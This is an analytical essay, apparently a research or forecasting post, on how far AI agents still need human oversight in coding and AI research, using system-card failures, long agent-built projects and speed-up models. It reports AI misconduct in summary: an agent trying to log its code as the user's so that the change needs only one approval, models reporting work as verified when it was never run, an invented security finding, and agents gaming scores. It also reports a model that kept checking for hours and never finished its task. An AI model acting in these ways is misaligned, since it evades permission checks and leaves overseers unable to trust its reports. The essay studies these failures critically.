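Anthropic doesn't describe anyone stopping the model during this work, so a person may have noticed the mistake only afterwards. It would have helped for a person to recognize that the fastest single time was a poor measure of success and to decide that the job was finished. Both take only basic statistics, which the model's notes show it already knew, so asking it whether the record was real would have told it nothing new.

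This was also the easiest of the three failures to prevent automatically. A program could score each version of the code by its median over a fixed number of runs and end the job once the median stopped improving. But somebody would have had to think of this beforehand, and closing one loophole may not be enough, as researchers found in Anthropic's weak-teacher project.

### Knowing when to check

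In the tutorial and API cases, the model could usually reach the right answer once the user had questioned a particular claim, but it couldn't identify which of its own claims needed checking. Apart from providing the fact about production models, the users helped more by questioning claims than by supplying information. Usage logs don't separate these two kinds of help.

A user who chooses well which claims to question might leave fewer errors than a script that asks "are you sure?" after every claim. In an invented example, a model makes 100 claims, five of which are wrong. When the script questions all 100, the model corrects four of the wrong claims but abandons four correct ones, as happened with the first answer about the API, so it still has five wrong claims. At the same rates, a user who questions only ten claims, including four of the wrong ones, would leave about two wrong on average.

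Asking for a test is safer, since a sound test won't turn a right answer into a wrong one. But tests take time, and there may be no quick way to test whether a tutorial is about the right subject.

The published cases may make users look like better judges than they are, because a user who doubts a correct claim and then has it confirmed has no failure to report. The collection can't show how many such false alarms there were or how much of the users' time they took.

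Anthropic considers failures like these hard to fix. It had known about them for months, had several employees working on them full time, and didn't expect more persistent feedback or better prompting to resolve them in general. Standing instructions might therefore have prevented these particular mistakes but not later ones.

Outside testers saw similar weaknesses in an early version of the model. They gave it an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. An experienced engineer would have needed between several days and a week to find, test and implement those four. The model missed the fifth partly because it had little time, and partly because it judged the quality of its ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The testers set a task instead of searching for failures,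 so the weaknesses they saw are less likely to be exceptions.

### What staff thought the model still lacked

Anthropic surveyed 18 employees. One considered the model a full replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had at least a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on the software around it.

The respondents' list of weaknesses goes well beyond the published cases. It includes verification, priorities, taste and managing ambiguous work that lasts a week. Supplying priorities or taste takes some knowledge of the organization or the field, so the API case, which involved little expertise, is a poor guide to what humans contribute in general.

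In May 2026, METR criticized an earlier Anthropic survey of the same kind while reviewing a risk report from February. In the report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about this because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was flawed, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because it had tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

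The April survey has some of the same problems. If the 18 employees were a random sample, one "yes" would be consistent with about 0.1% to 27% of all staff agreeing. Anthropic also suspected that fewer people would have said yes if it had discussed the question with them, as happened with the previous model. That may be right, but such discussions can bias the result if a company holds them only with people whose answers surprise it.

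In *Claude Mythos the System Card*, Zvi argues that Anthropic should have asked whether the answers ruled out the model being an entry-level replacement, rather than whether they were consistent with it not being one. He thinks they didn't rule it out. His objection is fair as it applies to the vote, since the one dissenter among the 18 could be right. The list of weaknesses is better evidence than the vote because it names specific faults that people could look for in later models.

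### The same faults in later models

Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 gives some idea of how common the faults were. Anthropic sampled 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version, had Claude pick out clear mistakes, and grouped them.

| Type of failure | Uses, out of 886 | Published example | What exposed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | Called a software release healthy after looking for only one kind of error | A production incident, then the user's questions |
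| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | Called a rebuilt workflow "verified end-to-end" without running it | The user ran it, and it failed |
| Worked around a block | 9 | Tried to record its code as the user's, so that the change would need one approval instead of two | An automatic permission check |
| Ignored an instruction or required step | 4 | Built a screenshot tool that might have disrupted the user's video meeting | The model found a better method in its own notes |
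| Invented details it had never observed | 3 | Reported a security flaw on the basis of a test it hadn't run | The user asked whether there was proof |

These add up to 73 uses, or about 8% if the groups don't overlap. The true rate could be higher, because the transcript may not show that a statement was false if nobody questioned it. It could also be lower, because some of the 41 guesses may have been correct.

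The release in the first row had been live for an hour when the model again reported no reason to undo it. It was searching for one error message while 77,000 errors accumulated under another name. Later it blamed the incident on a third type of error, which the user thought was out of place there. The alert for that error had gone off three and a half minutes before the change took effect, so the change couldn't have caused it. The user needed some experience with these systems to find the error strange, but a program could have compared the two times. The model acknowledged that this was the third time in one review that the user's suspicion had uncovered a real mistake.

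Anthropic also described four sessions that were close to average in the value of the work done. In two of them, the user had to correct the model. One user made the model run the final version of some code, because it had called the change verified based on a run from before its last edits. The other rejected a confident but wrong statement about how a product works. Four sessions is a small sample, but Anthropic didn't choose them for their failures, so they suggest that such corrections are a normal part of working with the model.

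Claude Opus 5, released in July, sometimes had the opposite problem. Anthropic found that it could spend hours on elaborate checks and never finish the task. In one trial, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to a particular muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. In two attempts, an early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one, after giving up on avoiding the similar protein, and nothing in the other, where it went silent for the last eight hours. With only three runs, the difference could be partly luck. If it is real, Opus 5 needed someone to tell it to stop checking and start designing. Both kinds of failure may have happened because neither model could judge how much checking a result needed.

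Anthropic listed no example failures for Opus 5 in AI research, so it is unclear how often the model stated guesses as facts in ordinary work. During training, it sometimes answered confidently when it was unsure.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reported familiar weaknesses: the model often stated easily checked guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, failed to verify important claims and ignored key instructions. The model also repeated actions that weren't working. Anthropic considered these weaknesses more modest than in some previous models, but gave no counts to compare with June's.

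Reckless actions had become less common, which Anthropic credits partly to better training and partly to stronger software controls on destructive commands. The largest remaining group of such incidents involved Claude destroying its own work. In separate behavioral tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had completed a task. The third failure from April, fishing for a lucky measurement, has no close match in the June examples or the September list, but neither is exhaustive.

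Another test measured how well models could find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers had already solved, given the code, logs and messages available at the time. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5, possibly because it ran shorter investigations. Both scored below 85%, the minimum Anthropic would expect from a model that could replace its research staff.

METR tested both Mythos models before release and found their judgment lacking. Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task and prioritized the wrong information. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on the tasks that needed the most judgment. METR noted that feedback in much AI research is sparse and expensive, so researchers need foresight and must create their own ways to find out whether they are right. This is a harder form of knowing when to check, so an agent that doesn't think to send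 one API request is unlikely to design a good experiment for a question that takes a week to answer.

The models also tended to accept false premises from the people they were helping, at least in biology tests. In April, graders saw Mythos Preview elaborate on unworkable ideas without challenging them. In June, Mythos 5 sometimes carried out plans despite having noticed flaws in them, and in September, Mythos 5.1 still built on whatever framing the user gave it. The problem has therefore been fairly persistent in biology, and the person giving the instructions may be badly placed to correct it.

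For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mainly describes successes from November, such as a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours, compared with eleven days for the earlier proof. A proof checker rejects every unsupported step, so a tendency to state guesses as facts does little harm in such work. Testers also found that the model communicates more clearly than its predecessors, which makes its reports easier to check but not necessarily more accurate.

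Anthropic reports that its staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude during tasks less and less often over the year to June 2026, even on the most open-ended work. This is a sign of steady improvement in ordinary use, though some of the decline could come from people checking less.

### Mistakes that people missed

Agents also catch errors that people make, though case reports about agents rarely mention them. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a production service, of a kind that engineers normally approve at a glance. The reviewer flagged it as critical because it would have broken authentication, the service's check of who is using it. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

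The AI reviewer found problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 problems each, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, though they may have ignored some incorrect ones without marking them. Human review had often been superficial. Anthropic said that only 16% of proposed changes received substantive comments before it introduced the tool. In the one-line change, the AI tool therefore found a mistake that a hurried person would miss, though a careful engineer might have done better.

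Automated review also checks every change, so nobody has to find the one-line change suspicious for it to be checked. Each review takes around 20 minutes, which is practical for changes to a company's code but would be far too slow for every statement an agent makes in conversation.

Some errors get past everyone. Anthropic estimates that its reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The rest would still have been discovered only after they caused problems.

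## Large projects run with little supervision

In those sessions, a user was present and could question the agent. During 2026, several developers instead let agents work for days on very large programs with hardly any supervision. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, which translates programs written in C into processor instructions. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a web browser written by thousands of agents at Cursor, the company behind the code editor. The Chinese news report *AI烧光16.5万美金，11天狂飙100万行代码！传统编程正走向终结* (凤凰网, 2026) covers the conversion of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The figures for the browser's size and token use come from Cursor's first report, as quoted in Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026).

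| Project | Code written | Running time | AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | Compiles Linux, but can't replace an established compiler |
| Browser | Over 1 million lines | 1 week | Trillions of tokens | Mostly runs; Cursor never meant it for outside use |
| Bun conversion | Over 1 million lines | 11 days, then months of fixes | About $165,000 | Released to millions of developers |

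People wrote very little of this code. Most of their work went into tests, instructions and the software that coordinates the agents, and they did much of it before the agents started.

### Tests for the compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran his project on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Whenever an agent's session ended, a script started a new one with the same instructions. The new session had no memory of earlier ones apart from notes in the project's files. An agent claimed a job by saving a small file, so that no other agent would start on it. There was no lead agent, and each agent usually picked the next most obvious problem. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions.

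The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites. But the programs it produces run more slowly than those from GCC, an established free compiler, even when all of GCC's optimizations are turned off. It also needs GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults and mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

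He put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback they gave. He collected good test suites, wrote scripts that compiled well-known programs, and added new tests when he saw the agents make mistakes. He kept the test output short so it wouldn't fill the model's limited working memory. He also added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours testing.

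Carlini did some of this while the project was under way. Near the end, when the agents were breaking existing features, he set up an automatic check on every change. He also had to step in when the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. With a test suite, each agent could work on a different failure, but the kernel was one giant job, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's repairs.

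Carlini had GCC compile a random majority of the kernel's files and left the rest to the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it didn't, the agents could give some of those files back to GCC and try again. With one faulty file among 1,024, halving the candidate files each time would find it in ten tests. This let the agents work on different files, and eventually their compiler could compile all of them.

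Carlini still oversaw the project as a whole, although each session ran unattended. He redirected the agents' work by changing the test, without telling them anything about the bug itself. He needed some experience to see why they were stuck and that an existing compiler could help. The agents might eventually have found the same solution, but nobody ran the project without his intervention to find out.

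### Corrections between runs of the browser

According to Lin, Cursor's week-long run needed no intervention once it had started. It followed a series of failed attempts that had been instructive.

Lin first asked a single agent to plan and build the browser, and repeatedly told it to keep going. It lost track of the work and declared success far too early. Next, a group of agents with equal roles coordinated through a shared file. Twenty of them got about as much done as one to three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also avoided difficult tasks. A version with fixed roles had to wait for its slowest worker. When one agent did all the planning and supervising, it would stop at random or claim to be finished, apparently because it had too many jobs at once.

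In the final design, a planner divides the project into parts and can hand each part to another planner to divide further. Workers see only their own jobs and report back when they finish. At its peak, the system recorded about 1,000 changes an hour. Lin found that requiring every change to be free of errors nearly stopped the work, so the team accepted a small, steady number of errors and suggested a final clean-up before any release.

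People also changed the instructions. When they told the agents to implement web standards, the agents spent their time on obscure features that hardly any website uses. Nobody had mentioned speed, and the agents neglected it until people added explicit requirements and time limits. The first simple browser had a structure that could never have supported a full one, and Lin blames the original specification for this.

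Most of these are corrections that a person could have made during a run. The Cursor team made them between runs, by rewriting the instructions or the coordination software and starting again. Nobody intervened in the final week, but the agents benefited from what people had learned from earlier failures. Measuring that benefit would require rerunning the first design and instructions with the same model and budget. Lin's before-and-after comparison can't measure it, because the team also switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

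The team can reuse its coordination software on other projects, so human time per project should fall. Lin still credits people with the taste, judgment and direction behind the research. He found it best to tell agents only what they couldn't already know, such as how to run a project's tests. This fits the SkillsBench result that long written guidance hardly helped.

### Conversions later in the year

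The Bun project is the best of these cases for judging practical value, because it replaced software that people were already using. Its lead developer, Jarred Sumner, built a framework for the agents, told them how to convert the code, and defined what counted as a correct result. The agents then made 6,778 sets of changes in 11 days.

At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read that much code once, so people can't have checked it line by line in 11 days. According to 凤凰网, the agents then spent several months fixing bugs and running tests before the release. The human contribution depends more on how much Sumner had to direct them in those months than on how fast the first version appeared.

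GitHub made a similar conversion, moving the program that runs its Copilot agent to about 800,000 lines of Rust. This is one of several large rewrites listed in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* (Tom's Hardware) describes an attempt to reconstruct the source code of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, a 2009 shooter game. The project used over 200 times as many tokens as Carlini's compiler, and 83% of the functions now match the original byte for byte, which is an unusually strict test and an easy one to run.

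In all three projects, an existing program defined what the new one should do. OpenAI used agents to build a new product of about a million lines, none of them written by hand, and estimates that this took a tenth of the usual time. People steered the agents throughout, but the team describes its job, much as Carlini describes his, as designing environments, specifying intent and building feedback loops.

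*Harness-of-Harness* (2026) is closer to a test of agents without either kind of help. Its agents develop a shooter game over several days from only a high-level description, and no automatic test can measure whether a game is fun. If players compared such games with ones that people had helped design, the results would provide some evidence about taste, which conversions can hardly provide.

### Greenblatt's projects and 15 minutes a day

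Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tried two even larger projects in early 2026. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimates that each would take a human between three and 30 years, and that the agents did between three and 12 months' worth of that work, which would be between about 1% and a third of the job. One of the resulting programs matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but had bugs and lacked features. The other looked likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. Greenblatt chose not to name the programs, so nobody else can check his estimates.

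He spent one to two hours writing instructions on what to pursue, which metrics to use and what infrastructure to build on, and reused much of this for other tasks. The agents' work would have taken a person three to 12 months, or roughly 480 to 1,920 working hours, so writing the instructions took less than half a percent of that time. This excludes the time he spent building the software that coordinated the agents. The percentage is also a poor measure of how much the instructions mattered, since a badly chosen metric could have made most of the agents' work useless.

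The agents still often made poor choices about priorities and tended to stop before trying any serious improvements. Greenblatt had to remind them which metrics mattered most, tell them to keep going, and ask them to clean up their code, although the original instructions already covered this. A script could send the last two reminders on a schedule. It could also repeat the first, but a person would be more likely to notice when the agents had started working on the wrong thing.

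Greenblatt guesses that having a person give the agents 15 minutes of tips every day or so would be well worth it. The agents' mistakes were often obvious even to someone who knew little about the project's current state, for instance when the agents had lost sight of the larger goal. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid developers in its first trial, 15 minutes costs $37.50. Carlini's agents used about $1,400 of computing a day, so on a project like his, daily tips would pay for themselves if they saved 3% of that.

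This is only a guess, and Greenblatt also found that agents weren't very good at acting on advice. The guess would be fairly easy to test by copying the project each day and giving the advice to only one copy.

Greenblatt's agents did much less on an AI research task that was also easy to check. They had to improve something already well optimized, and made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They had trouble finding good ideas, deciding which to pursue and dividing their time, so they mostly made small adjustments. On AI safety research projects, poor judgment was the biggest obstacle. Greenblatt partly made up for it by having the agents work more thoroughly, which meant doing more work of little value. Fifteen minutes of a researcher's advice might therefore help more on tasks like these than on the software projects, if the agents could use it.

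### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

The cases so far come from people who designed their own projects and decided when the result was worth publishing. *MirrorCode*, a 25-program benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, is more systematic. For each task, an agent gets documentation, sample tests, and a working program that it can run but whose code it can't read. It has to write its own version that produces exactly the same output, with no human help during the run.

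In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code for studying evolutionary trees. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer without AI between two and 17 weeks. The agent took 14 hours and cost $251. The best rebuilt versions of gotree failed one of the 2,001 tests, so no agent fully solved the task. Another agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days and cost $2,600.

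Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that for 17 of the 25 programs, at least one run produced a perfect copy, and for four more, the best run passed over 99% of the tests. The agents had the most trouble with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and an email authentication library. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs.

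The figure of 17 out of 25 counts the best of many runs, so someone who starts a single run should expect a worse result. If each run had a 30% chance of being perfect, six runs would produce at least one perfect copy 88% of the time. The models may also have seen some of the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some they did seem to have memorized. So memorization may have helped, but it is unlikely to explain most of the results.

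A good test was as important here as it was for Carlini. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests from the agent so that it can't just store the right answers, and scores the finished program in a separate environment without the original program. When Epoch AI told agents to try to cheat, none succeeded. Anthropic's researchers found it much harder to stop agents from gaming the score in their weak-teacher project, where the agents worked on an open research problem.

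An agent can also run the original program to find out, for example, what should happen when a file is empty. On a new product, it would have to ask somebody or guess. The original program's developers settled thousands of such questions, often over years. MirrorCode therefore shows that agents can do months of work without supervision when people have already made nearly all the decisions about what the program should do.

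### Why a cheap test helps so much

Greenblatt argues that agents do so well on such projects because checking the results is easy and takes few resources. An agent can write a set of tests, or use an existing one, and keep improving its program until the tests pass. It will still make bad choices, but the tests reveal many of them, and it can try again.

A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a program has 100 parts, and an agent gets each part right 90% of the time. Without tests, all 100 will be right only about 0.003% of the time. Now suppose tests catch a share d of the faulty parts, and the agent redoes every part that fails. If p is the chance of getting a part right in one attempt, the chance that a part is right once it has passed is

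p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

and all 100 parts are right with that probability raised to the power of 100.

| Share of faulty parts the tests catch | Chance that all 100 parts are right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 33% |
| 99% | 89% |

With the best tests, the agent needs only about 111 attempts to finish 100 parts, so redoing failed parts adds little work. A person who improved the tests to catch 99% of faults instead of 90% would raise the chance of success from 33% to 89% without changing the program. This fits Carlini's advice that the tests have to be nearly perfect. Greenblatt suggests that several AIs could write the tests independently instead, so that one model's mistake is less likely to ruin the project.

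The example assumes that repairing one part never breaks another. If each repair causes r new faults on average, an agent needs 1/(1 − r) repairs for every original fault. It needs two repairs when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the work never ends. The compiler may have been approaching this limit when Carlini found that fixes kept breaking other features. Messy code probably raises r, so code quality can matter even if only agents will read the code.

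Greenblatt estimates that the 50% time horizon is around 20 times longer on easy-to-verify software tasks that need no new ideas than on METR's tasks, and he thinks a factor well over 100 is plausible. He had expected a factor of about four. Multiplying METR's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 by 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks. This is near the bottom of his range of a month to several years for the best public models in March 2026. He thinks the horizon for 90% reliability is much shorter.

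Results that are easy to check also help developers train models, but Greenblatt thinks it matters more that agents can check their own work as they go. Agents seem to do far better when they can test their results themselves than when only the developer can test them, during training. If he is right, giving an agent a way to test its work could sometimes be as useful as giving it a better model.

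### Whether the work simply splits easily

Another explanation for the long horizons is that rebuilding a program may consist of many small jobs that a worker can do while knowing little about the rest. A person could pick one failing test, run the original program to see the correct result, fix the code, and check that nothing else broke. If a thousand people each did this for a few days, they might finish something that would take one person years. An agent working the same way would need a horizon of only a few days. Such a crowd would also write untidy code and make mistakes wherever there were no tests, much like the agents.

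Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that an hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and many projects that take years may be collections of jobs that each take a few weeks. One of her colleagues at METR has therefore suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. This is close to the time one person needs for METR's earlier tasks, of up to about 20 hours, but the two could be very different for longer projects.

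Cotra doubts that every project can be split up this way. Dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody has to understand the whole might take two months. A person who can divide work well could contribute a great deal before any agent starts, although agents can do at least some of the dividing, as Cursor's planners do.

The compiler fits both explanations. Its agents ran in nearly 2,000 sessions, each starting with no memory of earlier ones, and the average session accounts for only about 50 lines of the finished program. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, they could still easily test whether Linux worked, but they got stuck until Carlini found a way to divide the job. This suggests that an easy test isn't enough. But his method also helped the agents locate each fault, so it improved the test as well as dividing the work.

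To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need tasks on which checking and splitting don't go together. For example:

| | Easy to split | Hard to split |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | Rebuild a program with 40 separate commands | Find a faster method for one well-studied calculation |
| Hard to check | Write clear help pages for 300 functions | Design the structure of a new operating system |

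Agents should do well on both tasks in the first row if easy checking explains the long horizons, and on both tasks in the first column if easy splitting does. Greenblatt's AI research task is similar to the faster calculation, and his agents made little progress on it. That counts somewhat against checking as the full explanation, but the task also needed new ideas, and experts had already given it a lot of attention.

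Another approach would be to have a team of people rebuild a MirrorCode program, with every member replaced after three days. If the team needed only slightly more total labor than a stable team, few people would have to understand the whole project, and the human estimate of 17 weeks would exaggerate how hard the project is for an agent. If the team failed, the agents' success would be more impressive.

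The answer affects where people should put their effort. If checking matters more, they can extend what agents do by inventing tests for work that has none yet. If splitting up the work matters more, better tests won't help much with a job that requires someone to keep the whole design in mind.

### How good the code is

A program that passes its tests can still be hard to change later. Software Improvement Group, which sells code assessments, compared Cursor's browser and the C compiler with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people develop with AI tools. The company's *Agentic AI in software engineering works best with a human in* (2026) scores each from 1 to 5.

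| Project | How easy it is to change | How clear its structure is |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| C compiler | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| OpenClaw | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The company aims for a score of 4 in new software, and says that programs scoring below 2 are slow and risky to change, like neglected old systems. It found duplicated code and tangled connections in both of the agents' programs. It attributes OpenClaw's better scores to the people who set the boundaries between its parts and kept its code consistent.

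That may be right, but three projects are too few to establish it. A browser, a compiler and a personal assistant differ in how complicated they have to be. People rely on OpenClaw and have good reason to keep it tidy, while the other two were experiments to see how much agents could build. The two agent-only projects also differ from each other by 0.8 points, which is not much less than the 1.2 points between the compiler and OpenClaw. People closely supervised only one of the three projects, so there is no way to know how much their supervision affected its score.

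The company analyzed the code without running it, so it didn't measure how hard the programs are to change. An update to its tool also lowered the browser's first score from 1.3 to 1.1. The company has something to gain from the conclusion, because the article ends by recommending its product to companies whose agents write code faster than people can review it.

Other observers partly agree about the quality. Carlini calls the compiler's code reasonable but nowhere near the work of an expert. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a review by the compiler specialist Chris Lattner, who was generally impressed and expects design and stewardship to become more important as AI automates the rest of the work. Greenblatt's agents also wrote poor code, but he has since found ways of working that he thinks would have made most of it acceptable. If he is right, the quality gap comes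 partly from how people set up these projects, and closing it may not require someone to watch the agents.

A fairer comparison would run the same model several times with the same specification and budget, with a human architect in half of the runs. New developers would then make the same ten changes to each finished program without knowing which programs had an architect. The researchers would compare how long the changes took and how many things they broke.

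## What this implies for forecasts of fully automated AI research

Agents could greatly speed up AI research while leaving it far from full automation, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of developing better AI. The gap depends on how much of the work still needs people, and even a small share matters.

### What a small human share does to the total

Engineers use Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, to work out how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it speeds up. The same formula works for research. Let h be the share of the original working time that goes to tasks people still have to do at their old pace, and g the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. The whole then speeds up by

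S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/g)

S can't exceed 1/h, however large g becomes. Research can go at most 20 times as fast if 5% of the original work stays human, and at most 10 times as fast if 10% does.

| Share of original work that stays human | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
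| 0% | 10 | 100 | None |

If agents took over the last 5% of the work, they would remove the limit and change how research labor grows. A company has to find and train people, but it can run more copies of an agent as soon as it has the chips, and each better model improves all the copies at once. Better AI would then supply more research labor, which would produce better AI, with no human step to slow the loop. A forecast can therefore reasonably put much faster research and fully automated research years apart.

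The share h is measured against the work before AI, so it is easy to misjudge from what people do now. If humans keep 5% of that work and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the human part takes 34% of the new total time. Researchers who spend a third of each project on their own decisions may therefore already have handed over 95% of the original work.

Amdahl's law also assumes that research always needs the same mix of work, which is too strict. In a July 2026 note, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa looked at what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer implies. Suppose coding took half of people's time before AI, and every additional piece of research needed code and other work in the old proportions. Then even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. Kwa uses a more general formula, which in the notation above is

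S = [(1 − h)g^(σ−1) + h]^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ is how easily one kind of work can replace the other, and setting it to zero gives Amdahl's law. Kwa thinks σ between coding and other work at Anthropic is at least 0.5. A lower value would mean that staff code more than 23 times as fast as before and spend less than 17% of their time coding.

If a σ of 0.5 also applied to the last 5% of the work, the limit would be 400 times instead of 20. That is probably too high, because agents can make up for some missing judgment by building three designs instead of choosing one, but more code can't replace a decision that only a person is allowed to make. The eightfold increase also includes some code of little value, so people may have changed their mix of useful work less than the figure suggests.

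### From faster staff to faster progress

Making researchers faster doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because testing an idea for a better model takes computing power as well as labor. Someone who writes code four times as fast may wait just as long for a training run to finish. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that doubling the rate of progress would take far more than doubling headcount or hourly productivity.

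A simple way to convert uplift into a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI research as a whole speeds up, is a power law:

P = U^a

P is the progress multiplier and U is the uplift to all research labor. The exponent a measures how strongly progress depends on labor when computing power stays the same. If a is 1, progress is proportional to labor, and if a is 0, extra labor doesn't help.

Two estimates of what it would take to double progress imply very different exponents. In April, Anthropic put the necessary uplift at roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff had reported, or 40 times:

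2 = 40^a, so a = log 2 / log 40 ≈ 0.19

Kwa guesses that an uplift of 3.5 times would be enough:

2 = 3.5^a, so a = log 2 / log 3.5 ≈ 0.55

Kwa's guess uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. The exponents are assumptions, and Kwa points out that Anthropic hasn't published how it estimates its overall speed-up.

| Uplift to research labor | Progress multiplier if a = 0.19 | Progress multiplier if a = 0.55 |
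|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 times (Amdahl limit with 10% human work) | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 times (limit with 5%) | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 40 times | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| 100 times (limit with 1%) | 2.4 | 12.6 |

Whether people still do 10% of the original work or 1% makes fairly little difference to the pace of progress with the lower exponent, but a very large difference with the higher one. The table also shows why the fourfold poll mattered so much to forecasters. If it was accurate and the exponent is 0.55, the pace of progress had already doubled in March. Redwood Research said it would radically shorten its forecasts if it came to believe the figure.

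Cotra derives values in between step by step. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, their contribution has to more than double for total progress to double. For example, if algorithms supply 60 of every 100 units of progress and computing power supplies 40, doubling the total to 200 takes 160 units from algorithms, about 2.7 times as many as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this increase.

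Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the uplift to labor has to be four to nine times, the square of the gain in algorithms. Cotra thinks the uplift needed now may be about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. A doubling that requires an uplift of four to ten times corresponds to an exponent between 0.5 and 0.3.

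An AI company could narrow this down by randomly giving some research teams twice as many people but the same computing power, and comparing how much each team improves a model. With an exponent of 0.55, the larger teams should make about 46% more progress, but with 0.19, only 14% more. Larger teams spend more time coordinating, so doubling a team adds less than doubling everyone's speed, and the experiment would tend to underestimate the exponent. A careful measurement of uplift would also help, because the same pace of progress can come from a small uplift with a high exponent or a large uplift with a low one.

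The power law leaves out people's skill at choosing experiments, which could matter more when computing power is scarce. A researcher who picks the right experiment twice as often gets about as much from a given number of chips as someone else would from twice as many. If the two exponents add up to one, as in Greenblatt's formula, this skill is worth more when faster labor helps less, because a lower exponent for labor means a higher one for computing power. With an exponent of 0.19 for labor and 0.81 for computing power, choosing experiments twice as well would speed up progress by a factor of 2^0.81, or 1.75, almost as much as making every researcher 20 times as fast.

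### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the progress multiplier comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

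METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public part of METR's case depends on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

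The estimate drops to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The result also depends on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

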